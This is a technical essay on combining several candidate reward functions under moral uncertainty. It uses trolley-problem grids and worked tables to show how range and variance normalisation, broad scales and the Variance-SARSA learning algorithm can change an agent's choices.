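When each candidate reward function is normalised using its scores on the available options, adding an option can affect the decision even if it isn't the best option under any of them. The new option can change the spread of each candidate's scores, which changes how much weight that candidate's preference between the old options receives. This may be enough to reverse the choice between them.

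### The doomsday trolley

Ecoffet and Lehman demonstrate this with a version of the trolley grid in which the agent can also trigger a "doomsday" that harms many people. With five people on the track, the scores are as follows.

| Candidate | Switch | Do nothing | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-harm | −1 | −5 | −300 |
| Caused-harm | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Both candidates rank doomsday last by a wide margin, so the choice is still between switching and doing nothing. All-harm favours switching by 4, and caused-harm favours doing nothing by 1. The next table shows how these gaps change when the scale is set by the options on the menu.

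| Rule and menu | Divisor, all-harm | Divisor, caused-harm | All-harm's gap, rescaled | Caused-harm's gap, rescaled | Switch if credence in all-harm is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range, two options | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Range, with doomsday | 299 | 10 | 0.013 | 0.100 | 0.88 |
| Variance, two options | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Variance, with doomsday | 140 | 4.5 | 0.029 | 0.222 | 0.89 |

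With two options, the agent follows whichever candidate reward function it has more credence in. When doomsday is added as a third option, even an agent with 0.85 credence in all-harm does nothing, so the trolley hits five people instead of one.

Ecoffet and Lehman describe the effect in terms of voting power. Both candidates now use some of their power to vote against doomsday, and all-harm uses more, which leaves less for its vote on switching. Variance normalisation gives every candidate the same total of squared distances from its mean. In all-harm, 99.99% of that total comes from the distance between doomsday and the other two options, and only about 0.01% from the difference between switching and doing nothing. In caused-harm, the difference between switching and doing nothing accounts for about 0.8%. Both candidates therefore use nearly all their voting power to oppose doomsday, on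 which they already agree.

Doomsday also links the scales of all-harm and caused-harm, like the shared cases that philosophers use to match theories. Range normalisation treats 299 people harmed under all-harm as equal to 10 points under caused-harm. Switching loses one point under caused-harm, so it counts as much as harm to about 30 people. That exchange rate follows from the −10 that caused-harm gives to doomsday, and nobody chose it because it seemed right.

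A different score for doomsday would have had the opposite effect. The agent itself would cause the doomsday, so a version of caused-harm that subtracts one for every person the agent harms would score it at −300. The threshold for switching would then fall to 0.20 under both rules, and an agent with a credence of 0.4 in all-harm would switch only when doomsday was available. An agent following caused-harm alone would make the same choices in this example with either score, because doomsday is the worst option either way, so the score matters only when the system combines the candidates.

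### The condition for a reversal

Suppose that candidate 1 prefers A to B by a gap of *g*₁ in its own units, and candidate 2 prefers B to A by *g*₂. The system has credence *p* in candidate 1 and 1 − *p* in candidate 2, and it divides their scores by *s*₁ and *s*₂. It ranks A above B when *p* × *g*₁/*s*₁ is greater than (1 − *p*) × *g*₂/*s*₂, or equivalently when

*p*/(1 − *p*) > (*g*₂/*g*₁) × (*s*₁/*s*₂).

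The left side is the odds on candidate 1, and the right side is the threshold those odds must exceed. Adding an option leaves *p*, *g*₁ and *g*₂ unchanged but may change the divisors. If *s*₁ grows by a factor of *f*₁ and *s*₂ by *f*₂, the threshold changes by a factor of *f*₁/*f*₂. The ranking of A and B reverses exactly when the odds on candidate 1 lie between the old threshold and the new one.

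Under range normalisation, doomsday increases all-harm's divisor by a factor of 74.75 and caused-harm's by a factor of 10. The threshold odds therefore rise from 1 to about 7.5, or a credence of 0.88. If doomsday harmed only 41 people and caused-harm still scored it at −10, both divisors would grow tenfold and the threshold would not move. However bad an added option is, it doesn't affect the choice between the others if it increases both divisors by the same factor. It also can't reverse a comparison on which the candidates agree, because they favour the same option however they are weighted.

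The rules differ in which new options can have an effect. Under range normalisation, an option matters only if at least one candidate scores it above or below everything already on the menu. Under variance normalisation, even a moderate option can matter. If a menu has *n* options and a candidate scores the new one at a distance *e* from its old mean, its new variance is

*n*/(*n* + 1) × (*s*² + *e*²/(*n* + 1)),

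where *s* is the old standard deviation. The spread grows if *e* is greater than *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*) and shrinks if it is smaller.

For example, let candidate 1 score A at 1 and B at 0, and let candidate 2 do the reverse. With a credence of 0.48 in candidate 1, the system chooses B. Now add an option C, which candidate 1 scores at 0.5 and candidate 2 at 0. The standard deviations of their scores become 0.41 and 0.47, the credence in candidate 1 needed to choose A falls to 0.46, and the system chooses A. Neither candidate scores C above or below both other options, so a check for extreme options would miss it.

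### The experiment

Ecoffet and Lehman trained one agent on the grid without doomsday and another with it. For each candidate, a small neural network learned to predict the return from each move. Another set of networks learned to estimate the variance of each candidate's predictions, given the current credences. The agent took the move with the highest credence-weighted total of the normalised predictions. At the start of training, it instead moved at random one time in ten, and this rate gradually fell to zero. The credences changed between episodes, so a single trained agent could act on any of them.

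Training length and test cases were the same as in the experiment with the boosted penalty. With doomsday added as an option, the agent did nothing in many of the cases where it had switched without it, although it never triggered doomsday. Adding doomsday did not affect Nash voting, a rule under which candidates spend a limited budget of votes.

Each trained agent used a variance averaged over the situations it met rather than one calculated from a single menu, so the divisor for a given set of credences was the same whether two people or ten were on the track. The number of people could therefore affect the choice even with two options. The table gives the thresholds for a simplified grid in which the agent makes one decision per episode and X is equally likely to be any value from 1 to 10.

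| People on the track | Threshold without doomsday | Threshold with doomsday |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.78 |

Averaging over episodes does not prevent the effect here because doomsday is available in every episode. The real grid has many more positions and four moves at each step, so its thresholds may differ from these figures, but the direction and rough size of the effect should be similar. The single training run per grid is therefore again not a serious weakness. Ecoffet and Lehman also saved a plot every 500,000 steps to check whether the agents had settled. The only variance-normalised agent that did not settle was on a different grid.

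### Deleting options that no candidate wants

One remedy is to delete doomsday before computing the scale. Both candidates rank it below the other two options, so a program can easily detect that it is dominated. Ecoffet and Lehman agree that deletion would work in their example, but they point out that doomsday could no longer be deleted if a third candidate favoured it, however small that candidate's credence.

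Suppose the third candidate has a credence of one in a thousand and scores doomsday at 1 and the other options at 0. The remaining credence is split 60:40 between all-harm and caused-harm. Doomsday is no longer dominated, so it stays on the menu and stretches the other two candidates' scales as before. After range normalisation and weighting by credence, all-harm favours switching by 0.6 × 0.013, or about 0.008, and caused-harm favours doing nothing by 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.04, so the agent does nothing. If the credence in the third candidate were exactly zero, the agent would delete doomsday as dominated and switch.

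The third candidate assigns equal value to switching and doing nothing, yet including it determines which of the two the system chooses. Giving it a credence of one in a billion would have the same effect as giving it one in a thousand. A designer could ignore all candidates below some minimum credence, but the choice would then change abruptly at that minimum instead of at zero.

Deleting dominated options can fail even with just the original two candidates. Suppose a third option scores −300 under all-harm and 0.1 under caused-harm, where it is slightly better than doing nothing. It is not dominated, because it has the highest score under caused-harm. An agent with a credence of 0.6 in all-harm would never choose it, because its all-harm score is so low. But under range normalisation, adding it raises all-harm's divisor to 299 and caused-harm's only to 1.1, so the agent does nothing instead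 of switching.

Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that it may be possible to compute the variance using only the actions that the agent's current policy takes, and leave this to future work. The idea would need some development, because their policy takes one action in each situation, and the variance of a single score is zero. The scale and the policy would also depend on each other, so there might be several stable combinations, or none.

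### Copies and irrelevant detail

Deleting dominated options does not remove duplicates, since a copy is no worse than the original. Suppose theory one, with credence 0.51, scores options A, B and C at 1, 0 and 0, and theory two, with credence 0.49, scores them at 0, 1 and 0. The two sets of scores have the same spread, so A wins under all six rules.

Adding an exact copy of A changes theory one's scores to 1, 1, 0, 0, with a standard deviation of 0.50, and theory two's to 0, 0, 1, 0, with a standard deviation of 0.43. Under variance normalisation, A now gets 0.51/0.50 = 1.02 and B gets 0.49/0.43, or about 1.13, so adding the copy of A makes the system switch to B.

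| Rule | Credence in theory one above which A wins, after copying A | Choice at 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.50 | A |
| Max-mean | 0.40 | A |
| Mean-min | 0.67 | B |
| Variance | 0.54 | B |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.57 | B |
| Median deviation | 0.67 | B |

The threshold was 0.50 in every row before the copy was added. Adding a copy of theory one's favourite option increases theory one's weight under max-mean, but reduces it under mean-min, variance, mean absolute difference and median deviation. Since the direction of the change depends on the rule, the copy is probably not evidence of how strong theory one's preferences are.

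Longer menus can shift the threshold much further than from 0.50 to 0.54. With 1,000 options like C, 100 identical versions of A and a single B, the threshold under variance normalisation is about 0.91. A designer can easily produce such a menu by accident, because the agent on the trolley grid can reach the switch by several routes, which the designer may list as one option or as many.

In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong tests whether five of the rules are sensitive to copies and to details that no candidate considers relevant. Suppose a system will discover which of several worlds it is in before it acts, and all the candidates regard two of those worlds as identical. Armstrong thinks the scale should be the same as if the two worlds were one.

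| Rule | Unaffected by copies | Unaffected by irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Yes | Yes |
| Max-mean | No | Yes |
| Mean-min | No | Yes |
| Variance | No | No |
| Mean absolute difference | No | No |

An example helps explain the second column. A system is equally likely to receive proposal 1 or proposal 2, and must answer yes or no. On proposal 1, yes scores one point more than no under theory one, and one point less under theory two. On proposal 2, yes scores one point more than no under theory one, and the two answers score the same under theory two. Across the four possible policies, one for each pair of answers, the standard deviation of expected scores is 0.35 under theory one and 0.25 under theory two. When each theory's scores are divided by its standard deviation, the system says yes to proposal 1 only if its credence in theory one is above 0.59.

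Suppose that proposal 2 may arrive in any of 100 colours of ink, and that the colour doesn't affect either theory's scores. A policy can now give a different answer for each colour. In most of these policies, about half the answers to proposal 2 are yes, so the standard deviation of theory one's expected scores across policies falls to 0.25. The threshold for proposal 1 falls to about 0.50. A system with a credence of 0.55 in theory one therefore answers no to proposal 1 if its designer ignored the ink colour of proposal 2, and yes if the designer included it in the model.

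The range doesn't change, because the best policy still says yes to every colour and the worst still says no to all of them. The mean doesn't change either, so max-mean and mean-min also pass. Armstrong regards the failure of variance and mean absolute difference as a big worry, because it means a designer can't divide the world into relevant and irrelevant variables and consider only the relevant ones.

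These failures depend partly on giving every policy or option equal weight. If the two versions of A shared the weight of a single option, the standard deviations would be the same as before A was copied, and A would still win. Armstrong's framework allows unequal weights, and uses equal ones only when no other distribution is available. But real menus contain near-copies, which may differ slightly in what they cost or whom they affect. Someone must decide how similar two options have to be before they share a weight, and that decision can affect which option is chosen.

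Range normalisation passes both tests because it uses only a candidate's best and worst scores. This also makes it sensitive to extreme options. In the doomsday case, one new worst score raised the threshold to 0.88. A designer who adopts range normalisation to avoid trouble with copies will still have this problem.

### Cycles across menus

When every decision gets its own scale, the choices from different menus may not fit together. Three theories with rotated rankings show this.

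| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Each theory has a credence of one third. When the menu has only two options, the system again chooses the one preferred by theories with a majority of the credence, so it chooses B over A, C over B and A over C.

This is the familiar cycle of majority voting. The theories' scores don't prevent it, because normalising each pair separately discards the size of the gap between the two options. For example, it discards the fact that Theory 1 scores C two points above A but only one point above B. When all three options are available, the theories have the same spread and the options tie.

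*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* uses the same scores, with credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, to prove that every statistical rule of this kind produces cycles when it computes the scale from each menu separately. Before division by the common spread, C wins on the full menu with 1.1 points, ahead of B with 1.0 and A with 0.9. If B is withdrawn, A, which came last, beats C by 0.6 to 0.4.

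Cycles can cost the system money. Suppose it has A, and a trader offers to replace A with B for a small fee. If the system considers each offer separately, it accepts, then pays to replace B with C, and pays again to replace C with A. It now has A again but has paid three fees, which is worse than refusing the first offer according to every theory that counts fees as a loss. Sepielli similarly objects that Lockhart's version of range normalisation can recommend one course of action when another is better.

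Cotton-Barratt and colleagues see the cycles as a reason, though not necessarily a decisive one, to reject scales that depend on the current menu. They give more weight to the objection that such scales prevent some decisions from being more important than others under a given theory. Computing the scale from a wider set of options would address both problems.

### Whether menu-dependence is irrational

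The practical objection to menu-dependence is that it gives power to whoever controls the menu. The reversal condition shows that an opponent who wants to stop an agent from switching needs to add an option that stretches all-harm's scale much more than caused-harm's. Suppose ten people are on the track and the agent has a credence of 0.99 in all-harm. Under range normalisation, the agent will do nothing if the opponent adds a doomsday option that harms more than 8,911 people but still scores −10 under caused-harm. The opponent can do the same at any credence short of certainty by proposing something worse. The agent will refuse the proposal, so the opponent doesn't have to accept its consequences.

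The same opponent could also charge fees without a cycle among three theories. An agent with a credence of 0.6 in all-harm would pay a little to change its plan from doing nothing to switching. Once the opponent connected a doomsday button, the agent would pay again to change back.

One commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* warned that methods which enumerate possible actions are often impractical or open to exploitation by "adversarial enumeration". This kind of problem can also arise without an adversary, because any capable system always has many terrible actions available and its designer decides which of them to list. A designer who lists disasters for safety may unintentionally change the system's ordinary decisions.

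In other cases, a new option gives a good reason to choose differently. In a well-known example by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner chooses chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but chooses steak when it also offers frog's legs. The frog's legs suggest that the cook is skilled, so the steak is more likely to be good. The switch is rational even though the diner doesn't want frog's legs.

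A system can handle such evidence without a menu-dependent scale. Frog's legs on the menu raise the probability that the steak is good, and so raise the steak's expected score under any reward function that values good food. Adding doomsday to the trolley grid provides no such evidence. Switching still harms one person, doing nothing still harms five, and both candidates give these options the same scores as before. The doomsday option also adds no information about how strong the candidates' preferences are, because the reward functions already included scores for doomsday when it was unavailable. If those scores are useful for setting the scale, the system should use them whether or not doomsday is available.

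A bolder defence accepts that an unwanted option can change which option one should choose, even when it carries no information. Robert (2024), in *Expected comparative utility theory*, proposes scoring an option by how much better or worse it is than the best alternative in each possible state of the world, averaged over the states. The theory covers ordinary uncertainty with a single utility function, so it does not need to put several utility functions on a common scale. It is still menu-dependent because the best alternative depends on which other options are available.

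The philosopher Paul Bartha objected with the example of an assassin who has to choose between poison and a dagger. The target is equally likely to be at any of three venues.

| Option | Venue 1 | Venue 2 | Venue 3 | Expected utility | Comparative score, two options | Comparative score, three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | 12 | 6 | 6 | 8.00 | −1 | −1.00 |
| Dagger | 3 | 12 | 12 | 9.00 | 1 | −2.67 |
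| Larger dagger | 3 | 11 | 12 | 8.67 | – | −3.33 |

The assassin is about to use the dagger when a second one becomes available. It is slightly larger, which makes it more awkward in venue 2, but is otherwise the same. On Robert's theory, the assassin should now use the poison. The first dagger was 6 points better than its best alternative in venues 2 and 3. With the second dagger available, that advantage falls to 1 point in venue 2 and disappears in venue 3. The poison's comparisons don't change, because the first dagger is still its best alternative in those venues.

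In an earlier version of the case, the agent could press a button with either hand. Robert replied that the menu should describe all options in equal detail. If the agent can press the red button with either hand, it can press the green one with either hand too, and listing all four options restores the original choice. This reply doesn't apply to the assassin, who has only three weapons. In *The Principles of Rational Choice* (2025), Robert concedes that the verdict on the assassin case is counterintuitive but accepts it on the grounds that the option one should choose can differ from the option one should prefer.

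Robert also recognises that people could manipulate such a theory by inventing options, and suggests ignoring outcomes whose probability is extremely close to zero. This would exclude options whose effects depend on very unlikely outcomes. It would not exclude the larger dagger, whose three outcomes each have a probability of one third, or doomsday, which the agent is certain to bring about if it chooses to.

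Another objection is that agents who ignore small probabilities can lose money through a series of trades. Robert defines this kind of exploitation as involving choices based on preferences, and argues that an agent who follows the comparative theory does not choose that way. But the agent still loses the money. The assassin would pay a little to exchange the poison for the dagger and, after the larger dagger appeared, pay again to exchange the original dagger for the poison. The comparative theory therefore gives little support to menu-dependent scales. It has the same problem with control of the menu, and its argument for accepting the problem concerns a single utility function.

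Sen (1993) offers a more useful standard in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, arguing that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as objectives, values or norms. On this view, if an agent switches when given one menu and does nothing when given another, a critic who calls this inconsistent has to show that the change serves no purpose the designer has reason to care about.

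Designers compute the scale from each menu to give candidates with equal credence equal influence over every decision. That aim might justify some menu-dependence if the method achieved it, but the method equalises the candidates' total spread, and in the doomsday trolley almost all of that spread concerns an option that both candidates reject. On the only question in dispute, whether to switch, caused-harm's preference counts nearly eight times as much as all-harm's at equal credence.

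## The set of options behind the scale, and decisions made in sequence

A designer can keep the present menu from changing the scale by computing the scale from a larger set of options. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* calls a scale narrow if it is computed separately for each decision from the options then available, and broad if a single scale covers every decision the system might face. To build a broad scale, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues measure the range or variance of a theory's scores within each possible menu, then average the results, weighting each menu by the probability of facing it.

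### What a broad scale allows

Broad scales avoid the cycles that narrow ones produce, and they let a theory treat some decisions as more important than others. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that telling a lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian, and that a narrow scale removes this difference.

Suppose a system faces two kinds of decision equally often. In one it can tell a small lie that would do some good, and in the other it can break a minor promise to deliver aid. Utilitarianism favours both acts and Kantianism opposes both, by the amounts in the table. The last two columns give the credence in utilitarianism above which the system, using range normalisation, performs the act.

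| Act | Utilitarian gain | Kantian loss | Narrow threshold | Broad threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the lie | 1 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Break the promise | 100 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

The broad scale divides utilitarian scores by 50.5, the average of 1 and 100, and Kantian scores by 5.5. A system with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism breaks the promise and lies if it uses the narrow scale. If it uses the broad scale, it breaks the promise but tells the truth. This choice gives up 1 of the 101 utilitarian points at stake and saves 10 of the 11 Kantian points.

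A broad scale also prevents the doomsday reversal, as long as the calculation already includes some probability that a trolley decision comes with a doomsday option. But someone has to supply that probability. The next table uses the earlier scores for five people on the track and assumes that the system faces only this decision, sometimes with a doomsday option and sometimes without.

| Probability of a doomsday option | Divisor, all-harm | Divisor, caused-harm | Switch if credence in all-harm is above |
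|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 6.95 | 1.09 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 33.5 | 1.9 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 299 | 10 | 0.88 |

An agent with a credence of 0.7 in all-harm switches if the designer put the probability at 1% and does nothing if the designer put it at 10%. An opponent can no longer change the agent's choice by adding a button, but the choice now depends on that probability, which most designers would be guessing.

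Real systems face far more than two possible menus. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that people will often have very little idea where an option lies among all possible options, and that narrow scales are much easier to use. They reply that they are describing what makes a choice correct, not which rule a decision-maker should try to follow, which they treat as a separate question. This doesn't much help a designer, who needs a rule that a program can carry out.

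### Prior or current probabilities

The system could weight each possible menu by its current probability of facing that menu. The scale would then change whenever the system learned something about its future decisions, even if it learned nothing about ethics or about the options in front of it.

On Monday, the earlier agent with a credence of 0.7 in all-harm might think that one trolley decision in ten comes with a doomsday option. Its threshold is then 0.82, so it wants Tuesday's trolley left alone and would pay a little to have the switch locked. If it learns on Monday night that no doomsday devices exist, the threshold falls to 0.50, and on Tuesday it would pay to have the switch unlocked. It would then have paid twice, and the switch would be unlocked, as it was at the start. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn of this kind of problem, in which a decision-maker should choose one option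 while knowing that they would then wish they had chosen another.

They prefer the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the probabilities it would assign before considering any evidence, because these never change. On one view of probability, a person's prior is a psychological fact about them, and on another, rationality constrains what it can be. Two people may still have different priors, and so different scales.

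Gustafsson objects that what a conscientious person should do now cannot plausibly depend on the probabilities they once had. He also repeats a complaint from a review by Marcus Pivato that nothing justifies the prior except the theory's need for it. The first objection seems weaker for a machine than for a person, because a designer can openly store a fixed set of weights as a setting without claiming that they represent what the machine used to believe. Pivato's complaint still applies, since the designer has to defend the choice of weights.

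Weights do solve one technical problem, which is that some theories have no defined range. Under total utilitarianism, there is no best possible option because any happy population could be larger, so the range of the theory's values over all possible options is undefined. Their variance can still be finite if very large populations are improbable enough. If an option worth *k* points has a probability of one in 2ᵏ, for *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the variance is 2. But if each value is 1.5 times the last while the probabilities still halve, the variance is infinite, and dividing by it would leave the theory with no influence.

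Weights are less successful with duplicates. If two descriptions of one option share its weight, the variance stays the same, but Gustafsson points out that this doesn't help a narrow scale when a real second copy joins the menu. The original and its copy together have a higher prior probability than the original alone, so the variance can still change, and this can change the choice. On a broad scale with fixed weights, adding a copy to today's menu has no effect.

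### Theories whose values depend on the menu

Sepielli suggested computing the scale over all conceivable options at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject this partly because, on many moral views, an option's value depends on what else is available, so it has no single score to include in the calculation.

Many people think, for instance, that someone may decline to enter a burning building, but that anyone who does go in and could save two children at no extra risk must not save only one. A theory of this kind might assign these scores:

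| Menu | Do nothing | Save one | Save both | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the option of saving both | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |
| With the option of saving both | 0 | −5 | 2 | 7 |

"Save one" scores 1 on the first menu and −5 on the second. If each menu is equally likely, the system averages the two menus' ranges and divides the scores on both menus by the result, 4. The proofs in *Statistical normalization methods* allow for this by representing a theory as a separate set of scores for each menu, all in the same unit.

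The system may still rank saving one child above doing nothing on the first menu and below it on the second. If it does, one of its theories provides a reason for the change, just as the dinner guest has a reason for leaving the last apple.

### Whole policies as the options

Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* gets a broad scale differently, by treating the agent's policies as the options, because a policy is what the agent really controls. One calculation then sets the scale for the agent's whole lifetime.

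For range normalisation this is often the same as averaging over menus. If the agent's choices don't affect which decisions come later, the best policy takes the best option every time and the worst policy takes the worst, so the gap between them is the average range. In the example of the lie and the promise, the gaps are again 50.5 and 5.5.

The two methods differ for variance, where averaging over menus has a clear advantage. Irrelevant detail, such as the ink colour of a proposal, changes the variance over policies because a policy's choices for different colours partly cancel out. Averaging the variance within each menu avoids this, because a hundred colours, each with a hundredth of the probability, together contribute exactly what one colour did. In the earlier example, the threshold for accepting proposal 1 would stay at 0.59 however many colours the designer listed.

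Christiano objected that range normalisation gives weight to remote possibilities. He also pointed out that it could give overwhelming weight to a theory on which nothing very bad can happen, because such a theory has a small range. Armstrong replied that the range covers the expected values of policies, not the best and worst conceivable outcomes, so an improbable catastrophe counts only in proportion to its probability.

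This helps less than one might hope, because the worst policy is to try as hard as possible to cause a catastrophe. Suppose an assistant's ordinary decisions could change the number of people harmed over its lifetime by 100. If it devoted itself to causing a disaster that would harm 100 million people, it would have a one-in-10,000 chance of success. The expected harm is 10,000 people, so the range of all-harm grows from 100 to 10,100. If caused-harm scores the disaster at only −10, its range hardly changes. All-harm would then have about a hundredth of its previous weight in every ordinary decision. A more capable assistant would have a better chance of causing the disaster, so the number of people harmed would count for even less in its everyday choices.

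Armstrong's later post *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019) replaces the worst policy with a more realistic baseline. The baseline is a lottery that draws one candidate at random, with probabilities equal to the credences, and follows that candidate's best policy. Each candidate's scale is the gap between the value it assigns to its own best policy and the expected value it assigns to the lottery, so adding copies of a policy does not change the scale.

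The doomsday option also makes no difference as long as no candidate ranks it first. If a third candidate with a credence of one in a thousand ranks it first, the effect is small. With the remaining credence split 60:40 between all-harm and caused-harm, the weighted preference for switching falls from 1.50 to 1.26, and the preference for doing nothing falls from 0.67 to 0.66. The agent still switches, whereas deleting dominated options and normalising by range led it to do nothing.

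The drawback is that credence counts twice, which the post describes as the rich getting richer. Suppose two candidates have credences of 0.6 and 0.4, and each one's best policy scores 1 for itself and 0 for the other. The lottery gives the first candidate 0.6 on average, which is 0.4 short of its best, and leaves the second 0.6 short. Dividing each credence by the shortfall gives weights of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, so the first candidate has 2.25 times the influence of the second instead of 1.5 times. A compromise policy that scored 0.5 for the first candidate and 0.8 for the second would win if the system used the credences alone, but it loses under these weights.

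A commenter on the post asked what would happen if the winning policy became the new baseline and the process were repeated until nothing changed. In this example, the first candidate's best policy wins the first round. That candidate's gap is then zero, so its weight in the next round is infinite.

### Averaging over the states an agent visits

Philosophers usually treat an option as a whole possible world that the decision-maker can bring about. A learning agent chooses one small move at a time, so Ecoffet and Lehman had to decide which variance to equalise. They chose a broad scale, with weights that come from the agent's own experience.

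For each candidate *i*, let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, assuming that the system follows its compromise policy from then on. Let *μ*ᵢ(*s*) be the average of these values over the *k* actions available. The variance for candidate *i* is

*σ*ᵢ² = average over visited states *s* of [ (1/*k*) × sum over actions *a* of (*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *μ*ᵢ(*s*))² ],

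and in each state the system takes the action with the largest value of

sum over candidates *i* of *C*ᵢ × (*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *μ*ᵢ(*s*)) / √(*σ*ᵢ² + *ε*),

where *C*ᵢ is the credence and *ε* is one millionth, which prevents division by zero when a candidate is indifferent to everything.

Subtracting *μ*ᵢ(*s*) before squaring removes differences that the agent can't affect. Suppose each trolley episode began with an unavoidable accident that harmed anywhere from 0 to 1,000 people. If the formula pooled the scores from all states, the accident would inflate all-harm's variance so much that an agent would need a credence above 0.99 in all-harm to switch when five people were on the track. With the subtraction, the accident has no effect.

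The average also gives extra weight to candidates that distinguish between options at only a few steps. Suppose one candidate's values for two options differ by 1 at each of 100 steps, and another's differ by 1 at only one of those steps. Their variances are 0.25 and 0.0025, so their standard deviations differ by a factor of ten. At the step where both distinguish between the options, the second candidate's preference counts ten times as much. This resembles giving each candidate the same number of votes and letting the second use them all at one step. Ecoffet and Lehman derive the formula from a voting scheme of that kind.

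If the variances stay fixed, the agent maximises a single weighted sum of rewards, with weights *C*ᵢ/*σ*ᵢ. It then learns as it would with one ordinary reward function, a result that Ecoffet and Lehman take from 2003 work by Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars. Ecoffet and Lehman's algorithm, Variance-SARSA, therefore converges whenever the variances converge.

SARSA is an older learning method whose name lists what each update uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. In Ecoffet and Lehman's version, the agent takes action *a*, observes the new state *s′* and chooses its next action *a′* by the formula above, apart from the occasional random move. Each candidate's estimate of *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) then moves towards

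*W*ᵢ(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + *γ*ᵢ × *Q*ᵢ(*s′*, *a′*),

the reward just received plus the estimated value of what the agent will do next. (The discount factor *γ*ᵢ is 1 in their experiments.) At the same time, the estimate of each candidate's variance moves towards the variance of its values in the current state.

### The illusion of control

The next action *a′* has to be the one the system takes. Q-learning, a more common method, uses the best next action instead. With one reward function this is harmless, because the agent will eventually take that action. With several candidates, each candidate's estimates would be calculated as if that candidate alone controlled the agent from the next step on, an error researchers call the illusion of control.

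Ecoffet and Lehman demonstrate the error on a grid where the agent can stop the trolley by pushing a large man on to the track. A guard protects the man, so the agent must first lie to the guard. All-harm has no penalty for the lie. Caused-harm has one, but it is much smaller than the penalty for pushing. With five people on the track, the scores might be as follows.

| Course of action | All-harm | Caused-harm |
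|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 |
| Lie, then don't push | −5 | −0.5 |
| Lie, then push | −1 | −4.5 |

No sensible agent would lie and then not push, since under all-harm that is no better than doing nothing, and under caused-harm it is worse. Suppose, for simplicity, that a point counts equally under both candidates. Once the agent has lied, pushing gains 4 points under all-harm and loses 4 under caused-harm, so the agent pushes only if its credence in all-harm is above 0.5.

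Q-learning scores the lie under each candidate as if the agent would follow that candidate alone from then on. Under all-harm the agent would then push, so the lie seems to gain 4 points. Under caused-harm it would not push, so the lie seems to lose only 0.5. The agent therefore lies whenever its credence in all-harm is above 0.11. If that credence is between 0.11 and 0.5, it lies to the guard but then doesn't push, and the trolley hits five people.

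SARSA scores the lie by what the agent will actually do afterwards. If its credence is below 0.5, the agent wouldn't push after lying, so the lie gains nothing under all-harm and the agent doesn't tell it. The agent lies only when its credence is above 0.53, and then it pushes.

In the experiment, the agent trained with Q-learning lied without pushing in many cases. With Variance-SARSA this almost never happened, and Ecoffet and Lehman attribute the few exceptions to imperfect training near the boundary between doing nothing and pushing. The agent on this grid fluctuated around the right answer without fully settling, and they think gradually lowering the learning rate might fix this.

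### When learning never settles

A more basic difficulty is that the states an agent visits depend on what it does, so its behaviour determines the variances, which determine the weights, which in turn determine its behaviour. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case in which this loop has no fixed point for an agent that never randomises.

An agent has credence 0.5 in each of two theories. It first goes left or right, then chooses between two actions in the room it reaches. Going left is worth 0 under theory 1 and 100 under theory 2, and going right is worth the reverse. In each room, the theories agree on which action is better. In the left room, the worse action is worth 4 points less than the better one under theory 1 and 20 points less under theory 2. In the right room, these differences are swapped.

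Suppose the agent currently goes left. It then visits the starting point and the left room equally often and never enters the right room. At the starting point, each theory has a variance of 2,500. In the left room, theory 1 has a variance of 4 and theory 2 a variance of 100. The average variance is therefore 1,252 for theory 1 and 1,300 for theory 2.

Theory 2 has the larger variance, so its preferences shrink more. At the starting point, going right gets a total of about 0.013 and going left gets −0.013, so the agent starts visiting the right room. There the variances are reversed, and the weights favour going left. The agent switches back and forth for as long as training continues.

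All of this comes from an action that both theories reject. If the agent had only one action in each room, both averages would be 1,250 and the two directions would tie, whichever one it took. An unwanted option changes the choice here, as doomsday did. But here the agent's own choice determines which unwanted option enters the calculation, so the change undoes itself.

With these numbers, the problem arises only when the agent's credence in theory 1 is between about 0.495 and 0.505. If the larger cost were 200 instead of 20, the agent would never settle whenever its credence in theory 1 was between 0.31 and 0.69.

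If an agent goes left half the time, both theories have an average variance of 1,276 and the two directions tie, so the agent has no reason to change. Ecoffet and Lehman outline a variant, Variance-PG, that could learn such a random policy, and they expect it to always settle, but they did not test it. Variance-SARSA's variances settled in the examples where they trained it.

The agent in the example above keeps reversing itself because a theory loses weight when the agent follows it. Other schemes in which weights depend on results can have the opposite fault. In the repeated lottery, a candidate gains weight when the agent follows it, until it has all the weight. In the comments on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Christiano proposed weights that would equalise every candidate's shortfall from its best policy. He sketched a proof that at least one stable solution exists, but withdrew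 his argument that there is only one because it contained the same sign error as his dollar proposal.

### Plans that are worse according to every theory

Gustafsson argues that rules which avoid real comparisons between theories go wrong when decisions come in sequence. In the example, an agent has a credence of one half in each of two theories. A new paper contains a strong argument for one of them, but the agent doesn't yet know which. Reading it will raise the agent's credence in that theory slightly, say to 0.6. The agent will then face one of two choices, depending on which theory the paper supports.

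| News | Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
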